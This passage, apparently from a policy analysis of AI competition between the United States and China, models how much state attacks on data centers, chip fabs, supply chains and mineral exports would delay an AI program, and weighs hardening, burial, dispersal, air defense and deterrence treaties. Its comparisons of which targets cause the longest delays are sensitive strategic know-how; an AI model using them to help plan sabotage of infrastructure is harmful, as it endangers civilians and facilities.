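China can also slow the American program without attacking anything, by restricting exports of materials. Rhodium Group reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials. It refines nearly all the dysprosium and terbium, two rare earth elements used in almost every high-performance magnet. In October 2025 it announced that companies anywhere would need a Chinese license to trade magnets, or products derived from them, if Chinese dysprosium and terbium made up at least 0.1% of the materials. A truce with the United States the next month postponed the rule until November 2026. That same month Beijing promised unspecified countermeasures to the new American rule on rented chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

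Data centers and chipmaking depend directly on some of these materials. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which is used in the cores of fiber-optic cables, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much of this cable as an ordinary rack. Chipmaking tools contain rare earth magnets, tungsten and molybdenum. Rhodium Group expects that China might withhold these if the United States stopped the servicing of tools in Chinese fabs, so the two countries could damage each other's chip production. Dependence on China may also extend to simpler parts. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that advises Congress, points to the Chinese circuit boards in electronics worldwide and identifies older types of chips as a likely future vulnerability. China's share of older chip production rose from about 17%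 in 2015 to 40% in 2025.

Analysts disagree about how easily buyers could replace these materials. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years, and concludes that China will keep substantial leverage through the end of the decade. The July 2026 strike model describes dependence on these materials as less acute than China's dependence on foreign chip technology, and the materials as easier to replace.

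The eight years is the time needed to replace mines, and the setback to an AI program could be much shorter. Data center companies are rich and need only small quantities, so they could outbid other users, draw on stocks and pay for recycling. Even Rhodium Group thinks that a small network of germanium producers in the United States, Canada and Belgium could grow if data center companies guaranteed to buy their output, and that the 0.1% rule may be impossible to enforce widely. China first restricted germanium and gallium in 2023, and American compute has grown quickly since. This supports the skeptics, though China has not yet tried a complete and lasting cutoff of everything it could withhold.

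A cutoff of Chinese mineral exports would work slowly, because it would leave installed chips running and delay only new tools, cables and sites. It would also cost China export income and give its customers a reason to pay for mines elsewhere. But Beijing could tighten it, ease it or trade it away, which it could not do after destroying a fab.

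## From lost computing power to months of delay in capability

A developer that loses half its chips during a training run needs twice as long to finish the run. It usually doesn't need twice as long to reach a capability that is years away, because more chips will arrive in the meantime and better algorithms will reduce the number it needs. Suppose its stock of chips grows 2.25× a year, as AI 2027 forecast for the world, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. With half its planned chips, the program would run about four months late, even if it never made up the shortage.

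### Effective compute

The four-month figure depends on how fast the program's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows. When algorithmic efficiency triples, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the training compute, so 10,000 chips are as useful as 30,000 were before. These gains come from new model designs, better training methods and better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

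Estimates of the current rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, some of which cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5× |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× |
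| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× |

The 3.5× estimate matches a result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2× to 37×. Other published estimates include about 6× a year, and 16× to 60× for catching up with a capability that another developer already has. A developer that is behind can learn from the leader's publications and models, so the catch-up rates don't apply to a program at the front. The estimates differ partly because few developers have disclosed how much compute they used for models released after 2024.

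### What a tenfold loss costs

Suppose an attack leaves a program with a tenth of its planned compute, and it stays at a tenth. If the number and quality of its chips together grow by a factor g each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the program regains its old effective compute after:

recovery time in years = ln 10 ÷ ln(g × a)

| Algorithmic progress | If no new chips arrive (g = 1) | If compute grows 2.25× a year |
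|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 25 months | 14.5 months |
| 10× a year | 12 months | 9 months |

In the right-hand column, the program also stays that far behind its old schedule, because it keeps growing at the planned rate from a lower starting point. If no new chips arrive, it falls further behind every month. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold lead in compute with a lead of one to two years, which is close to the figures for 3× a year.

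The example assumes that the shortage stays tenfold, although new deliveries would soon shrink it after a single attack on data centers. It also assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before, even though researchers have a tenth of the chips for experiments. Finally, it assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A program forced back to smaller training runs might therefore lose some algorithmic efficiency as well as chips.

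The effect of a tenfold shortage on a model's abilities is harder to estimate. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance, roughly the gap between an average exam candidate and one who beats 84% of the others. The estimate is based on a few comparisons, such as GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and has large error bars.

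Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the horizon rises with training compute to the power of about 0.45 when the algorithms stay the same:

10^0.45 ≈ 2.8

A model trained with a tenth of the compute would therefore manage tasks about a third as long, putting it one and a half doublings behind. Task length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so the lag would be about ten and a half months. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would make the lag about four and a half months. The same loss of compute causes a shorter delay when AI is progressing faster.

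### How the July 2026 strike model works

The July 2026 model of strikes on AI compute applies the same reasoning to whole countries. It has four steps:

1. It sets a capability target, expressed as the effective compute needed to train a particular model. The main targets are two milestones from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027: an AI that is better than human AI researchers, and superintelligence.
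2. It forecasts how much compute the United States and China will have. World growth comes from AI 2027, and Epoch AI's data provide a starting point for each country's share and how it is spread over different sites.
3. It adds the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which algorithms improve as compute grows. Researchers need compute for experiments, and increasingly for AI systems that design and run the experiments.
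4. It removes the compute lost in an attack, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the program reaches the target.

The model repeats the last step with different shares of the stock destroyed, with and without an attack on the supply chain, and with a single attack or continuing attacks. It also compares leaving the surviving chips where they are with giving most of them to the country's leading developer.

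### Four kinds of attack

A simpler calculation, separate from the strike model, helps explain the results. In it, compute grows 2.25× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year whatever happens to the chips. An attack on the supply chain permanently removes 90% of later deliveries. The table gives the delay for a milestone that was one or three years away.

| What the program loses | Milestone one year away | Milestone three years away |
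|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 2.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 90% of future deliveries | 6.4 months | 12.6 months |
| Both | 14.5 months | 14.5 months |
| Both, plus 90% of the chips that still arrive | 25.6 months | 28.2 months |

In the strike model, destroying installed chips alone barely changes the overall timeline, even if the country loses 90% of them, because new deliveries soon outnumber the lost chips.

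An attack on the supply chain alone causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The strike model assumes that losing the advanced fabs and packaging plants would stop more than 90% of future compute for years, even if toolmakers and memory makers survived. As in the earlier fab calculations, the delay is longest early in the build-up and levels off around the time powerful models appear.

In the strike model, attacking both the chip stock and chip production doesn't raise the peak delay much, but the delay shrinks less if the attack comes later. Destroying the stock makes the program depend on new chips again, so a loss of production still matters close to the milestone. In the simple calculation, a program that has lost 90% of its stock and 90% of its deliveries always has a tenth of its planned compute. This is the tenfold loss from the earlier example, and it delays the program by 14.5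 months whenever it happens.

Continued destruction causes the longest delays. In this scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of new compute every month after the first attack. If the factories also ship only a tenth of the planned chips, the program keeps 1% of its planned deliveries. The program still makes progress in the simple calculation because its algorithms keep improving.

In the strike model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays a program by at most three years. The model's summary range for attacks on compute is one to five years, so the upper end must come from earlier attacks. The one-year minimum seems too high for an attack on data centers alone. Like the strike model, *Against racing to AGI* suggests that sabotage would slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently.

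### Pooling the surviving chips

If the government pools compute in the strike model, the leading project gets 90% of the country's surviving compute and of any added later, and uses all of it for research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and the supply chain.

The strike model assumes that customers normally take 37% of the leading developer's compute. If the developer starts with 15% of the national stock, as in the earlier example of reallocation, pooling replaces nearly all the research compute it lost:

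before the attack: 15% × 63% ≈ 9.5% of the national stock for research and training

after the attack: 10% surviving × 90% = 9%

The project has almost as much research compute as before, although the country has lost nine-tenths of its chips. The same proportions apply to later deliveries, so the project stays close to its old schedule. If the developer had started with a quarter of the national stock, it would have 57% of its planned research compute and be about 3.5 months late, compared with 14.5 months without pooling.

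If an attack stops only new chip deliveries, pooling could speed up the leading project. The existing stock would be intact, so the government could give the project 90% of it, more than nine times the research compute it had before. For almost three years, the project would have more compute than it had planned, even if no new chips arrived. In the strike model's example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan alarms Washington into pooling, which leaves the leading American developer with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

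Pooling has a financial cost that the calculation leaves out, besides the difficulty of linking scattered chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more compute. Taking chips away from customers would weaken that loop, and the government would have to replace the lost income to keep buying chips. A 90% share therefore seems more plausible during a national emergency of a year or two than as a lasting arrangement.

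More importantly, pooling chips after an attack offsets the loss only if the government wouldn't have pooled them anyway. Suppose a state that feared losing the race had already given its leading project 90% of the country's chips. The combined attack would then cut that project's compute to a tenth of its previous level, with little reserve to make up the loss. CSIS thinks China will probably centralize its chips anyway, so it would gain less from pooling after an attack.

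### Borrowed forecasts

The strike model takes its capability targets, compute growth and software progress from the AI Futures Project, so an error in that group's view of AI would affect several steps at once. Agreement with other forecasts may offer little reassurance. For example, one forecast of computing power in Europe up to 2031 draws heavily on the same group's AI 2027.

The strike model assumes a different share of world compute for China than its source does. The European forecast follows AI 2027 in assuming that this share will rise to around 15% by 2031, while the strike model lowers it to 9% by the date of the attack. With compute growing 2.25× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, the difference between 9% and 15% amounts to about three months, so it is a smaller source of error than the rate of software progress.

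AI Futures Project's *why america wins* argues that AI competition between the United States and China depends above all on compute. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. But Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the countries' best models has narrowed from an estimated 12–14 months to roughly two or three, despite American efforts to deny China chips.

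The newer gap is much shorter than a simple calculation from compute would predict. At 3× algorithmic progress, a sevenfold difference in compute equals a lag of about 12 months. If the follower's efficiency grows at the catch-up rates of 16× to 60×, the lag is only about five to six and a half months. That is close to the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for cyber capabilities, though smuggled and rented chips may also explain part of the narrow gap.

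An attack on the leader could cause a longer delay than an equally large attack on a follower, because a follower can make up some of its loss by learning from the leader, as long as the leader keeps publishing or selling its models. A leader that loses most of its compute has to make the next advances itself.

### If investment slows

The strike model assumes that the attacked country keeps to its original building schedule and spends whatever is needed to do so. If investment fell instead, the slowdown could cause a longer delay than the attack itself.

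Whitfill and colleagues estimate the effect of slower compute growth, but don't consider attacks. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of the compute available for experiments. If compute growth halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency and in the time horizon also halves. When they include human researchers as well, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead.

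Halving the growth rate in this sense would cut a program's growth from 2.25× a year to 1.5×, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A milestone three years away would then be delayed by about two and a half to three years. A one-time loss of 90% of the installed chips would delay the same milestone by half a month in the simple calculation, and perhaps by a month or two if the lost experiments also slow progress on algorithms.

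Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, which slows toward 2030. The model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% of the time seven years later than the old trend suggests. The exact dates may already be outdated, because the length of tasks AI can complete has since grown faster than the trend the researchers used. They tested the link between compute and task length on only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and call the results consistent with their theory but not decisive.

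Their result also depends on the assumption that AI systems can't speed up algorithmic research without more compute. In the strike model, AI-run research can speed up software progress, which is one reason its estimated delays are shorter.

### How much software progress depends on compute

The simple calculation lets algorithms improve at their old rate on a tenth of the chips. At the opposite extreme, algorithmic progress depends on compute alone. A program that had only a tenth of its planned compute would then make each algorithmic advance later too. Its delay would gradually approach its full lag in physical compute:

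ln 10 ÷ ln 2.25 ≈ 2.8 years, or 34 months

The delay would start at about 14.5 months, because the program would keep its existing algorithms. The estimated delay from the same lasting loss could therefore more than double if compute limits software progress.

Developers use a lot of compute for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. But researchers may not need this much, since a developer with fewer chips might choose its experiments more carefully.

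Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and a standard economic formula for research effort, F:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is the work of researchers, and γ sets the weight of each. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Extra researchers can make up for lost chips if σ is well above 1, but research needs both in fixed proportions if σ is close to zero.

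The two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. The first used total research compute and found σ ≈ 2.6. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and developers had shifted a larger share of their spending to it, as they would if compute and labor were good substitutes. The second used the number of experiments a developer could run near the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate of σ was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

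The value of σ matters a great deal after an attack. Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight and a developer loses 90% of its research compute but none of its staff. With σ at 2.6, research effort falls to about 46% of its old level, and the developer could restore it with two and a half times as many researchers. With σ near zero, effort falls to 10%, and hiring more people doesn't help.

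The data, 27 yearly observations of four companies, are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, far below the 90% estimate for OpenAI, although the two figures may use different definitions. Assuming the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

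More recent work leaves the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that compute and algorithms improved together in the past, so larger computers may account for some of the apparent progress in software. It also lists ways around a compute shortage, including better predictions from small experiments, cheaper experiments and algorithmic work that needs no experiments. A developer that had just lost most of its chips would have a strong reason to try all of these.

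### When AI does the research

Automating AI research would make a program more dependent on its chips in one respect. Human researchers can keep working after an attack on a data center, but AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. A fully automated program that lost 90% of its compute would lose 90% of its research labor and 90% of its capacity for experiments, so research effort in Whitfill and Wu's formula would fall to a tenth whatever the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

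*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines effective compute as the AI research input that physical compute can supply at current efficiency. The paper studies how AI could replace human research labor but leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back AI systems doing research.

Automated research can also create a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. They multiply the return on research effort, the effect of one extra point on research productivity, and the number of points a model gains when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7:

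1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

The acceleration sustains itself only if the result exceeds 1, which would require each point to raise research productivity by at least 15% rather than the estimated 9%. AI progress therefore still needs more chips, staff or other outside resources to keep accelerating. But Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and find that the feedback has been getting stronger.

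If the loop became self-sustaining, progress could accelerate without new chips. In the strike model, a determined state makes up for lost compute through better algorithms, new data centers and pooling, and eventually reaches superintelligence. But the remaining chips would still limit how fast it progressed. Suppose AI does all the research and would need three more months to reach some algorithmic advance. With half the chips and no new deliveries, the work could take up to six months, or less if the lost AI researchers had been duplicating one another's efforts. Losing half the compute could double the remaining time here, but the delay would be only three months because so little time was left.

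## Hardening, burial, dispersal and air defense

The delays calculated so far depend on how much an attack destroys. A facility's owner can reduce the expected loss in advance by strengthening the building, burying it, spreading its chips over more sites or defending the airspace above it. Some facilities are much easier to protect than others, so protection also changes which target is worth most to an attacker.

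These defenses became a practical concern in 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March and a Russian attack destroyed a data center in Kyiv in September. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, a Russian internet company, and a large one owned by Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, according to Digi24's *De ce sunt centrele de date rusești atât de vulnerabile*.

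### Stronger buildings

Ordinary data-center security keeps intruders out and keeps services running when equipment fails. Protecting against air attack requires separate measures. Operators can put screens around outdoor equipment and nets over it, an Uptime Institute analyst told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*. Adding these probably takes months rather than years.

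Russia appears to have the most extensive written guidance on protecting data centers. In October its digital ministry sent operators guidance on measures ranging from nets, jammers and camouflage to blast protection and underground construction, according to TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026). The guidance sorts data centers into strategic, economic and corporate sites, presumably so that the strategic ones get the most protection. An investment director at a Russian technology fund estimated that shelters, nets, sensors and backup connections would add 5–10% to the cost of a site, while an attack could destroy 87% of its value.

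If the protection always worked, it would pay for itself once the chance of an attack over the life of the site exceeded:

5% ÷ 87% ≈ 6%, or 10% ÷ 87% ≈ 11%

If it worked half the time, the threshold would be 11% to 23%. Few American operators would put their own risk that high, and the estimate comes from one investor in a country at war. The threshold might be lower for an AI site, because chips account for most of the cost and take up little space.

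American proposals are much smaller. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for $2 billion in extra cyber and physical defenses by 2030, federal security standards for data centers, and at least $500 billion more for AI computing. At the Russian rate, physically protecting $500 billion of new construction would cost $25 billion to $50 billion. The $2 billion would have to go to a few important sites or to cheap measures.

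Nets and screens help most against small drones and do little against a major power's heavier weapons. Oleksandr Olshansky, president of the company that owned the Kyiv data center, told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit. Even so, a stronger structure could save the chips when the rest of the building is lost, and the owner wouldn't have to wait in the queue for new ones.

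Partial protection helps a fab less than it helps a cluster, because damage to a small part of a fab can hold up the rest, as happened after the fire at Renesas. Moderate hardening therefore makes clusters somewhat less attractive targets relative to fabs.

### Building underground

Deep burial protects against nearly everything that nets and screens can't stop, but Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt that a state could use it to escape sabotage. They argue that building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and that the site would be hard to cool and expand.

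The time estimate would be decisive if it held everywhere. A major American site takes a median of 24 months, so by this estimate an underground one would take six to ten years. If compute grows 2.5× a year, the chips a country had at the start of even a four-year delay would make up only about 3% of its planned stock by the end.

Existing underground data centers suggest that the estimate fits new excavation better than conversion. Norway's Lefdal data center opened in a former olivine mine in 2017, within about two years of the start of construction. It has around 120,000 square meters of potential space and was planned for about 200 megawatts. In the Chinese province of Guizhou, Tencent has built tunnels with roughly 30,000 square meters of floor space, designed for about 300,000 servers. At a few hundred watts each, that many ordinary servers would draw on the order of 100 megawatts.

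The largest underground sites are perhaps a tenth to a fifth as powerful as the gigawatt clusters that developers are now building. Floor space doesn't limit their size. A gigawatt cluster has about 7,000 racks. At 3 square meters each, including aisles, they would need 21,000 square meters, less than a fifth of the Norwegian mine's floor space.

Heat is a more serious limit. Nearly all of the gigawatt has to leave the rock again. If water carries it away and warms by 10°C, the site needs:

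1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (4,200 × 10) ≈ 24,000 kilograms of water a second

That is 24 cubic meters of water a second, the flow of a small river. Lefdal uses cold water from a fjord, but few mines are next to one. At other mines, the operator would have to release the heat through surface equipment, and would usually bring in power from the surface too.

A rich country in a hurry would probably worry more about how long burial would take than about the cost. Several hundred billion dollars is less than the industry spends on chips and data centers in a year at the 2026 rate, and much of it would presumably pay for chips that the owner would need above ground as well. If a gigawatt site needed a million cubic meters of new caverns, and excavating and lining them cost $1,000 a cubic meter, the rock work would cost $1 billion, a few percent of the price of the finished site.

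Olshansky considers deep burial unrealistic for a commercial host, and he is probably right about a company of that size. For a government, the most plausible version is a group of converted mines, each of 100 or 200 megawatts, that together hold one important project. Expanding it would still be difficult, because each mine has a fixed amount of cooling and the program's demand for compute more than doubles every year.

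Burying a data center mostly shifts the risk from losing chips to losing power or cooling, which causes a shorter setback. It also makes damage hard to judge from outside, as the 2025 dispute over damage to Iran's enrichment plants showed. An attacker who couldn't tell whether a strike had worked might attack again unnecessarily.

### Spreading compute over many sites

Dispersal limits the damage from losing any one site, and it already works for ordinary computing. Olshansky's company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, so the loss of its Kyiv data center affected only about one customer in 20. The company had roughly doubled its computing capacity to achieve that.

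Owning several sites isn't enough without spare capacity. Yandex still had half of its data centers in October, but Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports disruption to email, payments and navigation. Sberbank said all its services continued normally after the attack on its data center, but Mint describes the site as still under construction, which weakens this as evidence for dispersal.

Training a model is harder to spread across sites than hosting a website. Chips that share one copy of a model exchange results many times within each training step, so they have to be close together. But different sites can each hold a full copy and work on different data. The sites then have to combine their proposed changes to the model's parameters before starting the next step.

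For a large model, these lists are enormous. With a trillion parameters and two bytes for each, a site has to send 16 trillion bits per step. Suppose there are two sites, a step takes ten seconds of computing, and the chips wait during the exchange:

| Link between the sites | Exchange takes | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion bits a second, every step | 1.6 seconds | 86% |
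| 1 trillion bits a second, every step | 16 seconds | 38% |
| 1 trillion bits a second, every 100 steps | 16 seconds | 98% |

The last row uses a different method. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and the sites occasionally merge their results. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters. The copies diverge between merges, so the model may learn slightly less from each operation, and this inefficiency tends to grow with the number of sites.

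In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. The chips were computing about 83% of the time, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and that November Microsoft linked large sites in two states so they could work on one job. A company with very fast private links can therefore train a full-scale model across distant sites. The public evidence for training over ordinary connections is limited to much smaller models. Frontier developers haven't said how much efficiency they lose by splitting training between sites.

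Suppose the loss is 10%. A training run that takes 90 days on one cluster then takes 100 days on ten linked sites. If one of the ten is lost halfway through, the run takes another 5.6 days. The earlier example put the delay from losing a whole concentrated cluster at about a month, provided that the developer had other chips to move. If p is the chance of an attack during the run, dispersal saves time on average only if:

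90 + 30p > 100 + 5.6p, so p > 41%

A developer would be unlikely to accept that trade just to protect one training run, even though it would also lose only a tenth as many chips. But developers already spread their clusters across sites when no single place can supply enough electricity, and in that case they get the protection without giving up anything more.

The industry is also concentrating computing power instead of dispersing it. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, describes American plans for campuses of 7 to 11 gigawatts and warns that they concentrate enormous value in a few fixed sites. At the number of chips per gigawatt used earlier, an 11-gigawatt campus would hold nearly 14 million H100 equivalents, about half of what the United States might have running at the end of 2026. The national total will be much larger by the time such a campus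 is finished, but a few of these campuses could still hold a large share of it.

### Air defense

Air defense can protect a facility without rebuilding it. After the March strikes, an analyst at RUSI, a British defense think tank, said that data centers can't be hidden but can have air defenses. Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor of technology policy, suggested that large operators might eventually buy their own air defenses, as shipping companies arm themselves against pirates. Kutuzov reports both comments.

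In peacetime, the law limits how operators can defend against drones. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down drones without official permission. Operators can install radar, cameras and radio sensors, but once they detect a drone, they may have no lawful response except to move staff to safety. A private air-defense system would need new laws or a military crew.

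Russia's experience suggests that a few guns at each site don't stop a large attack. Video of the strikes on Yandex seemed to show small-arms fire at the drones, from mobile teams or automatic turrets. Digi24, citing the Russian news site Meduza, concludes that Russia can mount a layered defense against drones only around Moscow. All three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit were outside the Moscow region. Moscow's strong defenses may have only diverted the attacks elsewhere.

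In judging whether air defense for an AI cluster is worth its cost, the value of the site matters more than the usual comparison between the price of a drone and the price of an interceptor. A long-range attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a top-end interceptor missile several million, so the defender may pay a hundred times as much per shot. But if 50 drones approach a $50 billion site and the defender fires two $4 million missiles at each, the defense costs $400 million, less than 1% of the price of the site.

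The supply of interceptor missiles is the tighter constraint. Manufacturers make only hundreds of the most capable ones a year, and armies want those to defend bases and cities. Guns and small interceptor drones are far cheaper, and Ukraine uses both widely, but they can't stop ballistic missiles. A defended site also needs crews and radar all year.

Dispersal makes air defense less effective because it replaces a few valuable sites with many less valuable ones. Ten air-defense units can cover ten data centers, but only a fifth of the sites if the owner spreads the same chips over 50. Fabs are few and fixed, so they suit air defense better than data centers or power supply do. No government could defend a whole electricity network, because it covers the entire country. If air defense were the only protection, the ranking would therefore shift from fabs and large campuses toward the grid,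 where attacks cause shorter outages and more harm to civilians.

Distance already gives large countries some protection. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centers to be inside their own countries, which shields them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The fabs in Taiwan that American developers depend on don't have this protection.

### Reserves and repair

Preparing to recover from a loss is also a defense, because it shortens the setback. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of compute a national security priority. Continuity depends as much on spare capacity as on physical protection.

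Electrical spares are the cheapest part. At the prices given earlier, a spare transformer pays for itself if it has more than about a 6% chance of saving a 100-megawatt site three months of delay. However, the shortage makes spare transformers hard to get.

Keeping reserve chips idle is expensive. If a developer with 4 million H100 equivalents set aside 5% of them, it would give up $320 million a month, at the earlier rate of $1.6 billion a month for a million chips, while the chips lost value. A government could instead pay companies for the right to take over working chips in an emergency. Customers would use the chips until then, and the owner would replace them on its normal schedule.

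A reserve matters more to a country that can't easily buy replacements. Mint reports that the Yandex sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia's A100 chips, which are difficult for Russia to replace because of export restrictions. An American company could wait a few months for newer and faster chips.

Fabs need a different kind of reserve, made up of trained engineers, process records kept in several places, spare parts for tools and, ideally, a finished building elsewhere. Together these could shorten recovery by years, but the spare building would cost money while sitting unused.

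### How much protection changes the delay

The earlier simple calculation, with compute growing 2.25× and algorithms improving 3× a year, roughly shows which protection helps most. Suppose dispersal and hardening cut the possible loss of installed chips from 90% to 30%, or new fabs in other countries raise the surviving share of chip deliveries from 10% to 30%. The table shows the delay to a milestone that was one or three years away.

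| Loss | Milestone one year away | Milestone three years away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of installed chips | 2.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% of installed chips | 0.8 months | 0.2 months |
| 90% of future deliveries | 6.4 months | 12.6 months |
| 70% of future deliveries | 3.9 months | 6.8 months |

For the milestone three years away, better protection of clusters saves about a week and a half, while spreading out chip production saves nearly six months. But fabs take far longer to build than nets or even converted mines, so a government would have to start building them well before it saw any danger.

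If a country protects only its clusters, fabs become relatively more attractive targets. For the milestone one year away, losing chip deliveries causes about two and a half times the delay of losing installed chips when the clusters are unprotected, and more than seven times the delay once they are protected.

### Would protection prevent an attack or provoke one?

Hendrycks and his coauthors want AI projects to remain vulnerable. MAIM deters a state from racing only if its rivals can still sabotage its project, so a state that fortified its data centers could race without fear. They therefore propose formal understandings against fortification, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strictly limit missile defenses so that neither could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation.

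Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, draw the opposite lesson from the same period. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow AI down.

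In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller explains the name through Cold War history. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, they had arsenals that could ride out such an attack, so neither had to act at the first alarm. Frelinger adds that this gave leaders time to correct errors and misunderstandings. By the same reasoning, a government that expects its AI program to survive an attack has less reason to panic about a rival's progress, and a rival that expects an attack to achieve little has less reason to launch one.

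Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM instead relies on both sides staying ready to strike first. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and hide, disperse, defend and harden their infrastructure.

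Much of the disagreement is about whether a data center is more like a city or a missile in the nuclear comparison. During the Cold War, the superpowers left their cities exposed but protected their missiles, and the ABM Treaty allowed each side a limited defense of one missile field. If an AI cluster is like a city, its exposure keeps its owner cautious, so protecting it weakens deterrence. But protecting it calms a crisis if it is like a missile that a rival might be tempted to destroy on the ground. Neither comparison fits well. A country whose clusters were destroyed could still retaliate with its ordinary forces, so it doesn't need the clusters to deter an attack the way it needed surviving missiles.

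The answer also depends on how suddenly AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side can impose its will. On that view, a state loses little by letting a rival's project survive. If a sudden breakthrough is possible, a fortified project could reach it without rivals being able to stop it, and Hendrycks and his coauthors have the stronger case.

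Even if protection is stabilizing once it is finished, building it may be dangerous. Suppose an attack today would delay a rival by 12 months, but by only three once a large underground site opens. A government that would rather wait loses nine months of potential delay if it holds off until then. Longer and more visible construction increases the temptation to attack early.

A ban on fortification would also be hard to define, because developers have other reasons to take some of the same measures. They spread clusters to find electricity, keep copies of their work in case of fire, and now have good reason to hang nets against drone attacks unrelated to superintelligence. An agreement could allow those measures and restrict only deep burial, much as the ABM Treaty permitted small defenses and banned large ones. Hendrycks and his coauthors also recommend building AI infrastructure far from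 cities. RAND's researchers would have little reason to oppose this, since an attack would harm fewer people and the data centers would be no harder or easier to destroy.

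## Escalation cost, and the arguments for choosing one target over another

A government that could destroy an exposed facility also has to consider what its rival would do next. The escalation cost depends on how many people the attack kills, how much civilians rely on the facility, whose territory it stands on, how many sites the attacker has to hit, whether the damage is reversible, and how much the world economy loses.

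### What makes one attack more dangerous than another

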